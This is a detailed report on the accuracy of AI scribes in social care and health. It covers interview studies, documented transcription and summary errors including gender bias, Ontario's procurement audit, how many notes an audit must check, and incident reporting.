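The most detailed evidence from social care comes from the institute's study, published in February 2026. Between spring and autumn 2025, its researchers carried out 39 interviews across 17 councils in England and Scotland, mostly with social workers who had used AI scribes. They also spoke to senior managers and to people who develop or evaluate the tools.

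Most of the social workers saved time, from two or three minutes here and there to half the time they had spent on documents. Some were working roughly nine to five for the first time in years. Bruff said the tools particularly helped neurodivergent staff, and that people felt more present in meetings when they didn't have to take notes. One social worker used the time to message children about ordinary things, such as how school had gone. Professional Social Work quotes others who could see four times as many people a month, or no longer turned on their laptops at weekends.

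Some interviewees also thought that the scribe recorded details they might otherwise have forgotten. If they are right, the omissions in its drafts have to be weighed against those in their own notes. Nobody compared the two kinds of record, so the interviews don't show which omits more.

Even the most enthusiastic users had found errors. The most serious was a draft that recorded suicidal thoughts when the person had "at no point" mentioned any. The social worker noticed and removed the passage, and said it could have had implications later if it had gone into the case note. CARE said that false warnings like this had appeared in official records, but according to Bruff the social worker corrected this one before it reached the council's system.

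Another worker said that the transcripts often included "gibberish". Bruff also described drafts with long passages about the weather or somebody's pets when the record needed to show that a child's parents were having intense arguments and the child was distressed. This problem is harder to spot than an empty heading because the page is full even though the important part is missing or buried.

The choice of template may explain some of the irrelevant material. Stephen Morgan said that the "general meeting" template in Dumfries and Galloway's scribe keeps talk of the weather and the football results, while the template for formal supervision drops it. His council also gave the supplier 10 or 20 anonymised examples of good case notes. That seems sensible, but a template that drops small talk could also drop remarks that only sound like small talk, such as a child saying that the dog hides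 when Dad comes home.

Some complaints were about language. One social worker called the way the tool referred to children "horrific" and spent a lot of time rewriting it, and several others found the drafts too formal and academic. An audit that only compared facts with a transcript would miss these problems, which matter because the child may read the file as an adult.

Some people spent two minutes checking a draft for glaring errors before pasting it into the council's system. Others spent up to an hour, and a few checked so carefully, line by line, that they saved no time. The carers surveyed by Meers and colleagues strongly preferred a checked summary to an unchecked one, but they might not count a two-minute skim as checking.

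*Empowering Social Service with AI* (Tan, Soh and colleagues, 2025) gives a hint of the same variation. In the study, 24 practitioners at a family service agency in Southeast Asia tried a drafting tool based on GPT-4 with anonymised files from their own recent cases. Three said they could simply "copy and paste" its reports, though one of the three would also correct mistakes, such as a client's nickname that the tool had misunderstood. The practitioners were trying a prototype in a discussion group, so their comments show what they were inclined to do, not what they would have filed.

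The councils in the institute's study disagreed about where to allow scribes. Some banned them from statutory assessments, mental capacity decisions and safeguarding, while others allowed or even encouraged them there if the person agreed and the worker reviewed the result. Only some police forces prohibited AI recording, so the rules could differ between two otherwise similar child protection meetings. Social workers often had to decide for themselves. Some said they would not use a scribe with a person who had paranoia or schizophrenia, because it would distress the person. Views of the risk ranged from seeing "loads and loads of risks" to thinking the main danger was forgetting to press record.

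Many social workers preferred to use scribes in meetings with other professionals. Some never recorded visits and dictated their notes in the car afterwards. Dictation changes which errors are likely. If the social worker forgets to mention Joan's falls while dictating, they will be missing from both the recording and the draft, so comparing the two would not reveal the omission. An error rate for recorded consultations is therefore of very little use in estimating how often notes dictated this way contain errors.

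### Why the interviews can't give an error rate

Interviews are a good way to find out what kinds of errors occur and how people deal with them, but they can't show how common the errors are, because nobody counted the drafts.

Suppose 30 of the interviewees had each read 200 drafts, and one of them described an invented reference to suicide. The reported rate would be one in 6,000 drafts. But if reviewers notice only a third of such errors, and only half of the people who notice one mention it in an interview, the true rate would be six times higher, or one in 1,000. These numbers are made up, and the interviews provide no real ones. People who agree to be interviewed may also be unusually keen on the tools or unusually annoyed by them.

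Bruff reported that no interviewee thought errors were getting into their own records, but that people worried about errors they saw in their colleagues' work. Everyone may have been sincere, since people can't know about errors they have missed, but unless the interviewees were much better reviewers than their colleagues, some of their own records probably contain errors too.

He attributed the lack of figures to how councils evaluate the tools. Most do their own evaluations and focus on time saved, because they bought the tools to cope with a shortage of staff and money. A few did in-depth evaluations that involved people with experience of care, and others wanted to but couldn't afford it.

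The government's recent publicity also focuses on time. On 20 November 2026 it published its first guidance on AI covering both children's and adult social care in England. The guidance is non-statutory, according to the Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026). The announcement, the Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026), cites a 63% cut in administrative time in Swindon's pilot and an average assessment conversation of 30 minutes, compared with the 35 the council reported. It gives no figure for the accuracy of the assessments.

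### Summaries that played down women's needs

Sam Rickman's *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025) measures gender bias using real social care records. Language models summarised the records of 617 older people from a London council, once as written and once with the person's gender swapped. The needs in each pair were identical, so a consistent difference between the summaries had to come from the model's treatment of gender.

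He compared two models from 2024, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, with two from 2019 that served as a benchmark, Meta's BART and Google's T5.

Llama 3 showed no gender difference on any measure, according to eWeek's *Study*. BART and T5 showed small differences, and Gemma showed the largest. In one pair of summaries, the man was described as having "a complex medical history", and the woman with the same level of ability as "living in a townhouse". Local Government Lawyer reported that Gemma's summaries were more likely to omit or downplay women's care needs than similar needs in men.

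This is largely an omission. The woman may well have lived in a townhouse, so a judge looking for unsupported statements would have no reason to flag the sentence. A checker that first listed the facts in her record could detect that her medical history was missing, but only if it rated the history as important. A language model does that rating, and one with Gemma's tendencies might rate a woman's needs as less important.

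Unlike most omissions, which affect people at random, these repeatedly affected women. They could therefore shift care away from women across a whole council, even though each summary looked reasonable. It is not known whether this has happened. Rickman compared the wording of summaries and did not test whether social workers would have made different decisions after reading them.

Newer models have since replaced both Llama 3 and Gemma. LSE said that over half of England's councils use language models to support social workers, but that figure is not specific to Gemma. The contrast between the two models is the more lasting result. They came out in the same year and summarised the same records, but only one treated women differently, so a buyer can't tell whether a product is biased just from knowing it contains a language model.

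### Whose speech the software gets wrong

In 2024, researchers tested Whisper, OpenAI's widely used transcription model. DailyAI's *AI transcription tools generate harmful hallucinations* (2024) reported that Whisper invented text in 1.4% of transcriptions, and that 38% of those inventions were harmful. It invented text more often for people with aphasia, a difficulty with language that often follows a stroke. People with aphasia may pause for a long time to find a word, and software trained on fluent speech might fill the silence with invented words.

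Fortune (2024) reported that when a speaker said a boy was going to take an umbrella, Whisper added a garbled passage about a "terror knife", in which he had killed a number of people. In another recording, the speaker mentioned "two other girls and one lady", and Whisper added that they were Black. It also invented a medicine called "hyperactivated antibiotics". According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the researchers worried that such text could enter a formal record as the speaker's own words.

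Whisper wrote these sentences into the transcript itself, so a social worker would need the audio or her own memory to catch them. But this is an old test of one model, and its 1.4% shouldn't be used as the rate for a scribe on sale now.

More recent accounts still describe unequal performance. The social workers interviewed in 2025 reported mistakes with accents and dialects in particular. Bruff said that academic research had found these tools could perform worse for people with speech impediments, some accents or a first language other than English. *La transcription automatique en ses limites* (Guillaud, 2026) cites Charlotte Blease, a researcher at Uppsala University, who says that errors are more likely when several people take part, or when the patient has a complex medical history or limited English. A single visit to an older person whose daughter is present could easily meet all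 three conditions.

These accounts identify people who may be at higher risk, but they don't measure how much higher the risk is. A council would need separate error rates for the groups it serves, because a good average could hide poor results for the few people with aphasia or advanced dementia. Errors in the records of people with dementia are also hard to spot. If a man with dementia says something confused and the software turns it into something different but equally confused, a reviewer may assume that he said it.

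When a conversation goes through an interpreter, each answer is spoken twice, once in a language that the scribe may not transcribe properly. If the scribe uses only the English half, the draft will attribute the interpreter's mistakes to the person, and checking it against the English transcript won't reveal them. At the agency Tan and colleagues studied, workers who held a conversation in another language wrote their notes in English or translated them by hand. This can also introduce errors, but the worker had understood what the person originally said.

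Figures for adult patients are also a weak basis for predicting how well a scribe will transcribe a six-year-old, who may mumble, change the subject or use family words for things. Some social workers also told the institute about children who were uncomfortable with a recording device after bad experiences of police interviews. In Dumfries and Galloway, some parents or carers refused the scribe but no children did, and Morgan thought the imbalance of power might make children more likely to go along with it. Children who dislike being recorded may say less, so even a perfect transcript could lack things they would otherwise have said.

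### A model that read child welfare files

Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, also studied real case notes, but their study didn't involve drafting. They worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency that was worried it stayed involved with some families longer than necessary, and wanted to know whether software could track families' progress.

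Each family had a service plan with specific activities, such as a father learning to control his anger. The researchers gave one case note at a time to a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which could run on their own computers so that the notes didn't have to be sent elsewhere. The model had to summarise each note, then answer yes or no to whether the summary showed that someone was working on a given activity.

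The researchers chose 100 of 720 families at random, 25 from each of four groups based on how long the case had lasted. Moon read and labelled all 6,031 notes on these families herself, and consulted two colleagues at the agency about the doubtful ones. The table compares the model's labels with hers. Kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Length of case | Same label | Kappa | Unrelated notes that the model marked as related to the plan | Related notes that it missed |
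|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 145 days | 80.4% | 0.60 | 26.5% | 13.5% |
| 146 to 232 days | 78.2% | 0.55 | 32.4% | 13.5% |
| 233 to 387 days | 72.7% | 0.40 | 47.0% | 14.6% |
| 388 to 840 days | 73.0% | 0.47 | 38.2% | 13.4% |

The model did worse on longer cases, mainly because it marked notes as relating to the plan when they did not. Suppose a family in the third group has 60 notes, of which 30 relate to the plan. The model would mark about 26 of those 30, plus 14 of the others. A manager who looked only at the total of 40 would overestimate how much work was being done on the plan, and might leave a stalled case alone.

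Some of the mistakes had simple causes. If a plan mentioned a safety plan or a support system, the model tended to count any note about safety or support. The researchers had removed people's names, so the model couldn't always identify which parent was meant to do something. It also missed a note about a mother's mental health treatment because it failed to interpret the hospital's abbreviation or the term "Form 1". A newer model given the names would probably avoid many of these errors.

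Other notes had no obvious right answer. One plan said the agency would help two separated parents work with a mediator. The parents argued so much that the caseworker reluctantly ended up arranging the children's visits between them. A manager might not count this as work on the plan, because mediating wasn't the caseworker's job. But it could also count, because caseworkers often do such things to build trust with a family. Even the researchers who worked at the agency had to talk through cases like this.

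In the longest cases, the plan went out of date. A parent might be expected to improve communication with a child, then be put under house arrest and be unable to visit. The notes no longer covered the plan because the family now had more urgent problems.

These percentages come from sorting notes, not writing them, so they aren't error rates for AI scribes. They also partly reflect one reader's judgement. But a supplier could similarly get an overly favourable result by testing a scribe on short, simple cases. And if trained staff have to discuss what a note means, two auditors of a care record may well disagree about whether a draft is wrong.

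This kind of work is also hard for outside researchers. They can test software on shared collections of medical notes, but Lin, Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services*, found no public collection of written case notes that follow people over time. Removing names isn't enough to make such notes safe to share, because the sequence of events can still identify someone. Lin and colleagues also argue that clinical models are unlikely to work well on case notes, which track matters such as housing and benefits over months or years.

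In response, they created 3,137 artificial notes about 87 invented clients, modelled on the private records of a US housing agency. The artificial notes are useful for training and early tests, but they miss a lot. Among real clients with more than one note, only 4.3% had a history close to that of an invented client. When the comparison was with a random sample of the same number of real clients instead, the figure was 18.6%. The artificial notes also contained too many sentences about referrals and too few about how clients responded. A scribe could therefore do well on the artificial notes and still mishandle what people say about their own lives.

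### Care homes and home care

A care home's records are mostly short entries by many different people, and the next shift acts on them within hours. Much of the case for sign-off depends on the signer being a named professional who could lose their registration. In England, care workers don't have to register with a professional body, so that part of the argument doesn't apply to most of the people who would check these entries.

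*Developing an LLM-based documentation support system with care workers* (Koeszegi, 2026) describes a prototype for Austrian nursing homes that turns recordings of care workers and residents into documentation. Over 15 months, 24 care workers and 19 residents helped shape it. The team first recorded four mock interactions, then 40 real ones. All the summaries contained something useful for the record, but they also included material that was inaccurate or didn't belong there. Some of the problems arose because the model drew conclusions that the conversation didn't justify.

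The published result doesn't separate inaccurate material from irrelevant material, so it gives no error rate. It does give a reason for caution about tests with actors, which many of the clinic studies used. Real use exposed requirements, including some about privacy and autonomy, that hadn't come up earlier in the design. A resident may feel very differently about a microphone when a care worker is helping her to wash.

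One prototype in one country gives the manager of a care home little evidence, and it gives none about home care, where the worker is usually alone with the person and has to leave for the next visit. The lack of figures matters because the tools could spread quickly. The Department of Health and Social Care says that four in five care providers in England already use digital records, which cover almost 90% of the people who draw on care. In September 2026 it published *Using AI in adult social care*, advice for providers that covers tools for care planning and assessment. The charity behind the survey that Lepone reported has said that providers need more support to use AI safely.

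The errors found in clinics suggest what to look for first in social care. All three scribes in the census recorded plans as though someone had already carried them out. Suppose Joan's care worker says, "I'll leave your lunch in the microwave," and the draft reads, "Joan had lunch." The worker is running late and approves it. If this happens every day for three weeks, the record will show that Joan has been eating regularly even if she hasn't, and the first sign of a problem may be that her clothes no longer fit.

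## Which audits and incident reports would reveal harm

Anyone who audited those three weeks of Joan Pritchard's care notes in the usual way would find a dated, signed entry for every visit. Fairweather (2026) points out in *Who audits the AI scribe?* that a standard notes audit checks structure, such as whether an entry has a date, an author and a plan. It isn't designed to test whether the entry is true. That worked tolerably when people wrote the notes, but a language model nearly always gets the format right, so even its worst drafts can pass.

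The law in England requires care providers to keep accurate and complete records and to have auditing systems, but doesn't specify how many records to check. The local custom is often to check five to ten records per clinician a year. NHS England asks services to audit notes from AI scribes and has drafted 15 measures for suppliers, including rates of fabrication and omission. But according to Fairweather, nobody specifies how many AI drafts to check, what to compare them with, or what error rate is acceptable, so each service has to decide for itself.

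### Tests before purchase

A buyer can play the same recordings to several products and compare the notes with what people said. Because the buyer knows what each recording contains, the comparison can reveal omissions as well as fabrications. Actors can record conversations that include a quiet "no" or a television in the background. An average score can hide inaccuracy. Ha and colleagues rated each note on seven items, from 1 (poor) to 3 (excellent), and averaged the ratings, so a note with the worst mark for accuracy and full marks for everything else would still score 2.7.

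Ontario ran a test like this but gave the results very little weight. Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's purchasing agency, drew up a list of approved AI scribes that health professionals could buy starting in April 2025. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes how the agency chose them. Bidders first declared that their products met certain requirements, such as producing comprehensive notes. Supply Ontario then sent them all the same two simulated consultations, and medical professionals judged the resulting notes.

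All 20 approved vendors had submitted notes with inaccuracies. Nine products added something that nobody in the recordings had mentioned, such as a referral for therapy or the finding "no masses found". Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes, and six of those did so in both.

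These errors cost the vendors little, because accuracy carried only 4% of the marks.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Share of total | Average for approved vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 |
| Accepting the standard contract | 53 | 10% | 47 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |
| Controls on bias | 10 | 2% | 6 |

The pass mark was 371 points out of 530, with no minimum for any single criterion. A vendor could have scored zero for accuracy, bias controls and every security criterion and still passed with 407.

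Nobody observed the products in use, either. Vendors generated the notes themselves and signed a statement that they hadn't edited them, so a vendor could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result. Vendors also had to describe how they controlled bias, but they didn't have to supply test results.

Supply Ontario rejected the recommendation to give accuracy, security and bias more weight because it considered the existing balance of mandatory and scored criteria appropriate. It agreed to set minimum scores, require bias tests and consider live demonstrations. The Auditor General had cited NHS England's Class I medical device requirement as an example. Two months later, the MHRA decided that plain scribes are not medical devices.

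The responsible minister, Stephen Crawford, stressed that the errors came from testing and not from appointments, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. These notes harmed nobody, but the products that wrote them went on the approved list. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a think tank, called the inaccuracies a manageable risk if buyers are disciplined and people review the notes. The audit gives reason to doubt that buyers are disciplined. Doctors had guidelines on reviewing notes but didn't have to confirm in the software that they had done so. Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run*, written by doctors, calls the extent of Supply Ontario's reliance on vendors' own unverified information the most significant finding.

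Two recordings are also too few to rank products. If all 20 products had a one-in-four chance of fabricating something in each note, about nine would do so at least once in two notes. So the 11 products with no fabrications may have been no better than the other nine.

### A pilot on real visits

A pilot tests the product on the service's own visits. Taylor and colleagues developed a method that other services could copy. They asked the 31 doctors in their two-month pilot to assess ten drafts on each of two days, using a short online form with four questions:

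- Does the draft contain something from the visit that is inaccurate or attributed to the wrong person?
- Does it leave out anything you would have recorded without the AI?
- Does it contain anything invented?
- Does it include or omit anything that might lead to unfair treatment of a vulnerable or legally protected group?

Doctors also rated the harm each error might do, from 0 for negligible risk to 5 for serious and imminent risk. Reporting the results of an ECG as those of an echocardiogram, a different heart test, scored 2. Wrongly telling a patient to start aspirin for ankle pain scored 4. Filling in the form took a median of 38 seconds.

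The team also gave each note a score out of 4, by adding up the results of this formula for the four questions:

score for each question = 1 − (0.2 × severity)

A note whose only error was an invention of the highest severity would score 3.0, while a note with three errors of severity 2, under different questions, would score 2.8. A manager who looked only at the total score could therefore overlook the most dangerous notes. It is safer to also keep a separate count of notes with an error rated 4 or 5, as the team did.

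The main weakness is that the doctors rated drafts of their own visits, with no recording to check against. A doctor who misses an error at sign-off will probably miss it again in an audit. Despite reminders, most assessed fewer drafts than requested, so the team received 356 assessments instead of 620. The doctors were also volunteers, and the severity ratings depended on their individual judgement. Taylor and colleagues suggest that future studies have several reviewers compare each note with the transcript.

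The question about bias may also have missed cases. Doctors reported bias in only four notes, but it often shows only when someone compares notes about different people, as with the summaries of Mr and Mrs Jones.

Harvey and colleagues also relied on clinicians to audit their own notes. They explain that independent validation is difficult because the underlying models are proprietary. That makes it hard to predict which errors a product will make, but someone other than the clinician can still compare a note with its recording without knowing how the model works.

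### How many notes to check

Suppose a scribe makes a serious error, such as losing the "not" from Joan's sentence about the bath, in one note out of 200. If an auditor checks *n* notes chosen at random, then:

chance of finding at least one such error = 1 − (1 − 0.005)^*n*

With ten notes, the chance is about 5%. To reach 95%, she has to check 598.

Small audits will therefore usually find no serious errors, but that is weak evidence that such errors are rare. If an auditor finds none in *n* notes, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below roughly 3/*n*. The table gives the exact limits.

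| Notes checked, with no serious error found | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26%, about 1 in 4 |
| 50 | 5.8%, about 1 in 17 |
| 120 | 2.5%, about 1 in 40 |
| 598 | 0.5%, 1 in 200 |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, 1 in 1,000 |

The Australian trial *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes. Even if all 18 of the scribe's notes had been perfect, the scribe could still plausibly make a serious error in 15% of its notes.

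A home care agency that checks ten notes a month and finds no serious errors in the first year can conclude only that such errors probably occur in fewer than one note in 40. If its staff write 100 notes a day, there could still be two or three serious errors daily. Checking 598 notes would take the agency five years, and by then the supplier would probably have changed the product many times.

Sixty agencies that pooled their results could check 600 notes in a month. A council that buys care from dozens of agencies could organise this. The agencies would need to use the same version of the same product and choose notes at random. They would also need to use the same review standard, since the share of notes that Fox and colleagues found flawed ranged from 28% to 97% depending on the standard they applied.

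Pooled notes are also worth slightly less than their number suggests, because notes from one agency tend to resemble one another:

effective number of notes = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here *m* is the number of notes from each agency, and ρ measures how alike an agency's notes are, from 0 (no more alike than any other notes) to 1 (identical). If each agency contributes ten notes and ρ is 0.05, the 600 notes give about as much information as 414 independent ones. The average could also hide a severe problem at one agency, perhaps because the software handles many of its clients' speech badly. An agency that finds a serious error should therefore check more of its own notes immediately, whatever the pooled result.

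The figure of 598 notes assumes that the auditor never misses an error. If she catches only half of them, she needs about 1,200 notes. If she finds one error in 600 notes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 110. Common faults can be found with much smaller samples. Checking 29 notes gives a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one note in ten.

### Routine checks against the recording

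The most informative routine audit compares the recording, the AI's draft and the signed note. In Joan's case, the auditor would hear her say that she can't get in the bath without help, see that the draft said she could, and check whether the social worker corrected it. Repeated over many notes, this comparison gives the error rate of the drafts, the share of errors that staff correct, and the error rate of the final record. Software should choose the notes, because staff who choose their own may avoid the messy ones. The service must also save the original draft so that the auditor can tell the AI's errors from the professional's.

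Listening to 598 ten-minute consultations would take about 100 hours, but listening to 598 assessments of 90 minutes each would take nearly 900. A council could listen to a few recordings in full and use transcripts of the rest to pick out the passages on falls, medicines and safety to listen to. The auditor would then miss anything that the speech recognition had left out of those transcripts entirely.

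A recording also can't show whether what people said was true. If the care worker said that she would leave Joan's lunch in the microwave, the auditor can use the recording to correct the note "Joan had lunch". But to find out whether Joan ate it, someone would have to ask her, check the bin or weigh her.

### Keeping the recordings

These audits are possible only if the recording still exists. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* says services could delete the recording and transcript once a professional has signed off the summary, unless they are needed to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. Services can therefore already keep them for audit. But the guidance also suggests that staff tell patients the recording "will be deleted once I have checked that the notes are accurate". A service that keeps recordings for audit would have to change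 that sentence.

*Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* (2026) cites research that found suppliers have no common standard for handling audio and transcripts. The paper argues that suppliers should redesign their products so that they can be audited, with a record of who spoke when and published figures on transcription errors. Until they do, buyers have to put these requirements in their contracts.

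Keeping recordings puts people's privacy at risk. A ninety-minute recording from Joan's kitchen table might include Carol's health, a neighbour's divorce and Joan crying, and very little of that belongs in a care record. The Ontario audit describes a hospital breach in 2024 in which an unapproved AI transcription tool recorded a meeting about patients and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff.

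It also creates work, because people have a right to copies of their recordings. NHS England tells services to be able to supply them within a month and to pause deletion when someone asks. If a person disputes something in a recording, the service has to mark it as inaccurate so that nobody relies on it later. But the same right could help Joan, because the recording would prove what she said about the bath.

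A service could keep only a random 5% of recordings for two months, restrict access to the auditors, and delete each one after checking it. Everyone being recorded should know that their recording might be kept, but staff shouldn't know which ones the software has chosen, or they may check those notes more carefully. This would be enough for auditing a sample of notes, but 19 out of 20 people who complained would find their recording gone. If services kept every recording until the person had seen the note and had a chance to correct it, they could settle many more disputes, but people would have less privacy.

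### Planted errors

Fairweather observes that nobody routinely measures whether busy professionals catch the errors in the text they sign. A service could test this itself by planting errors, including omissions, in drafts and checking whether reviewers catch them. The drafts should preferably be of the reviewers' own recent visits, because the test partly measures their memory.

An error planted to test staff review would be as dangerous as any other if it reached a person's care record, so the software must block filing until it has removed the error. Using copies of old drafts is safer, but staff will then know that it is a test and may read more carefully than usual. If staff find 12 of 20 planted errors, the true share they catch could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. That is enough to show that staff miss many errors, but too imprecise to compare two teams.

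Planting known errors in a sample of records shows how many the auditors miss. If they miss a third, the service needs a larger sample and its published error rate is too low. The test can't show how often the scribe makes mistakes, and it covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

### Comparing groups of service users

NHS England tells services to confirm that a scribe works well for people with different accents, and warns that speech disorders can affect the results. A random sample is a poor way to check this. If 5% of the people a council assesses have aphasia, a random sample of 600 notes will include about 30 of theirs. Even if the auditor finds no serious errors in those 30, the true rate of serious errors for people with aphasia could plausibly be nearly 10%. The council should sample more notes from the groups most at risk and report each group's results separately.

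The council can also run tests that change only one thing. People with different accents could read the same script aloud, or the scribe could summarise the same case with only the person's gender swapped, as in Rickman's study. Any consistent difference in the notes must come from the product. This works less well for aphasia or dementia, which actors can't imitate reliably, so it would need volunteers who have these conditions.

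None of these checks would reveal harm to people who avoid care because they object to the scribe, since those people won't appear in any sample of notes. NHS England also asks services to monitor whether any groups hesitate to seek help for this reason.

### Testing again after an update

An audit result applies only to the version the auditor checked. NHS England tells services to check whether changes in what a product does alter its regulatory status. But a supplier could replace the language model without adding functions, and the product's regulatory status would stay the same even if its notes got worse.

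Routine sampling would be slow to reveal a rise in serious errors after an update. To have an 80% chance of detecting that these errors had doubled from 1 in 200 notes to 1 in 100, a service would need to check about 4,700 notes from before the update and 4,700 from after it.

A quicker method is to keep the recordings from the purchase test, run them through the new version before staff use it, and check each note against a list of the facts it must contain. Since the conversations are identical, differences between the notes come from the update or from random variation, and repeated runs can help to tell the two apart. The service should keep some of the recordings secret from the supplier, which could otherwise adjust the product to do well on them. If actors made the recordings, the service can keep them indefinitely without the privacy problem that recordings of patients raise. The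 test will miss faults that arise only in situations the recordings don't cover.

Taylor and colleagues also propose tracking the share of notes that staff edit heavily and the share they don't edit at all. If the share of unedited drafts suddenly rises, checking a few dozen against their recordings would help show whether the drafts have improved or staff are reviewing them less carefully.

### Incident reports

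Incident reports can reveal errors too rare to appear in any realistic sample, and sometimes their consequences. But someone has to notice the error, recognise that the scribe caused it, and report it.

Very few people report problems with AI scribes to the MHRA. Its Yellow Card scheme, which collects reports of problems with medicines and medical devices, received five reports about the tools in the twelve months to the beginning of May 2026. According to Patient Safety Learning (2026), which summarised an HSJ investigation, they covered incorrect information, errors in saving files, and patients' consent. Experts said they would have expected more, given how widely GPs already used the tools. When HSJ searched the reporting website for the 23 suppliers registered with NHS England, it found only three. People could report the others on a separate form, and the MHRA added the missing 20 after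 HSJ asked about them.

Experts told HSJ that many providers didn't know about the system or were too busy to use it (*Regulator ‘missing many AI incidents’*). The National Commission heard similar complaints in its call for evidence (HTN, 2026). The five reports therefore provide almost no evidence of how safe the tools are.

Doctors report far more when reporting is easy. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) analysed comments that US doctors had typed into the scribe's app, in data covering 470 doctors and 50,123 encounters. Of the comments about safety, 72 (18.5%) were about medication, including wrong doses and invented details. Many of these doctors had presumably caught the error in the draft, so their comments aren't equivalent to Yellow Card reports. But they show a supplier where its product goes wrong, and a service could ask for the same information.

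Some clinicians may not regard an inaccurate draft as an incident. When Pulse, a magazine for GPs, covered the reporting rules in August 2025, one reader found it odd to report suspected inaccuracies to the MHRA, since he assumed that AI notes were only a first draft. If everyone took that view, the regulator would hear only about errors that clinicians had missed when signing off the notes.

NHS England directs concerns about medical devices to the Yellow Card scheme, and wants safety concerns to go through local incident systems that feed a national NHS database, Learn from Patient Safety Events. Because plain scribes are not devices under the July decision, Yellow Card reports about them could fall without the tools becoming any safer.

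Omissions are the least likely errors to appear in either system. If Joan breaks her hip in January, the hospital will record a fall. Nobody there will know that she mentioned two earlier falls to a social worker in the summer, or that the assessment left them out.

To find such cases, a council could take every serious fall, upheld complaint and reversed decision over a year and check whether a scribe had drafted any of the records behind it. Staff would need to know which records a scribe had drafted, and NHS England already recommends adding a line to letters and summaries to show that a scribe helped write them. This review would be the most direct way to find out whether anyone has been hurt, but it couldn't give an error rate, because it would leave out errors that did no visible harm.

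### The national investigation

The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) announced an investigation into scribes on 6 August 2026. According to HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals*, it did so because adoption was accelerating although nobody fully understood the safety implications, and because national work had focused more on efficiency than on risk. HSSIB also found signs that the routes for reporting AI incidents were too immature to give confidence that anyone was identifying new risks.

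The investigators will look at how scribes have contributed or might contribute to harm, what risks they pose, and how people understand accountability for the scribes' safety, locally and nationally. The law firm Mills & Reeve, in *AVT* (2026), expects the investigation to include scribes that aren't medical devices.

The investigation covers only acute hospital care for adults, so it won't examine needs assessments, care homes or children's records. But its findings on why errors get past review may well apply to social workers too. HSSIB expects to report in summer 2027 and has invited patients, families, carers and staff to describe their experiences before then, which could bring in cases that nobody reported at the time.
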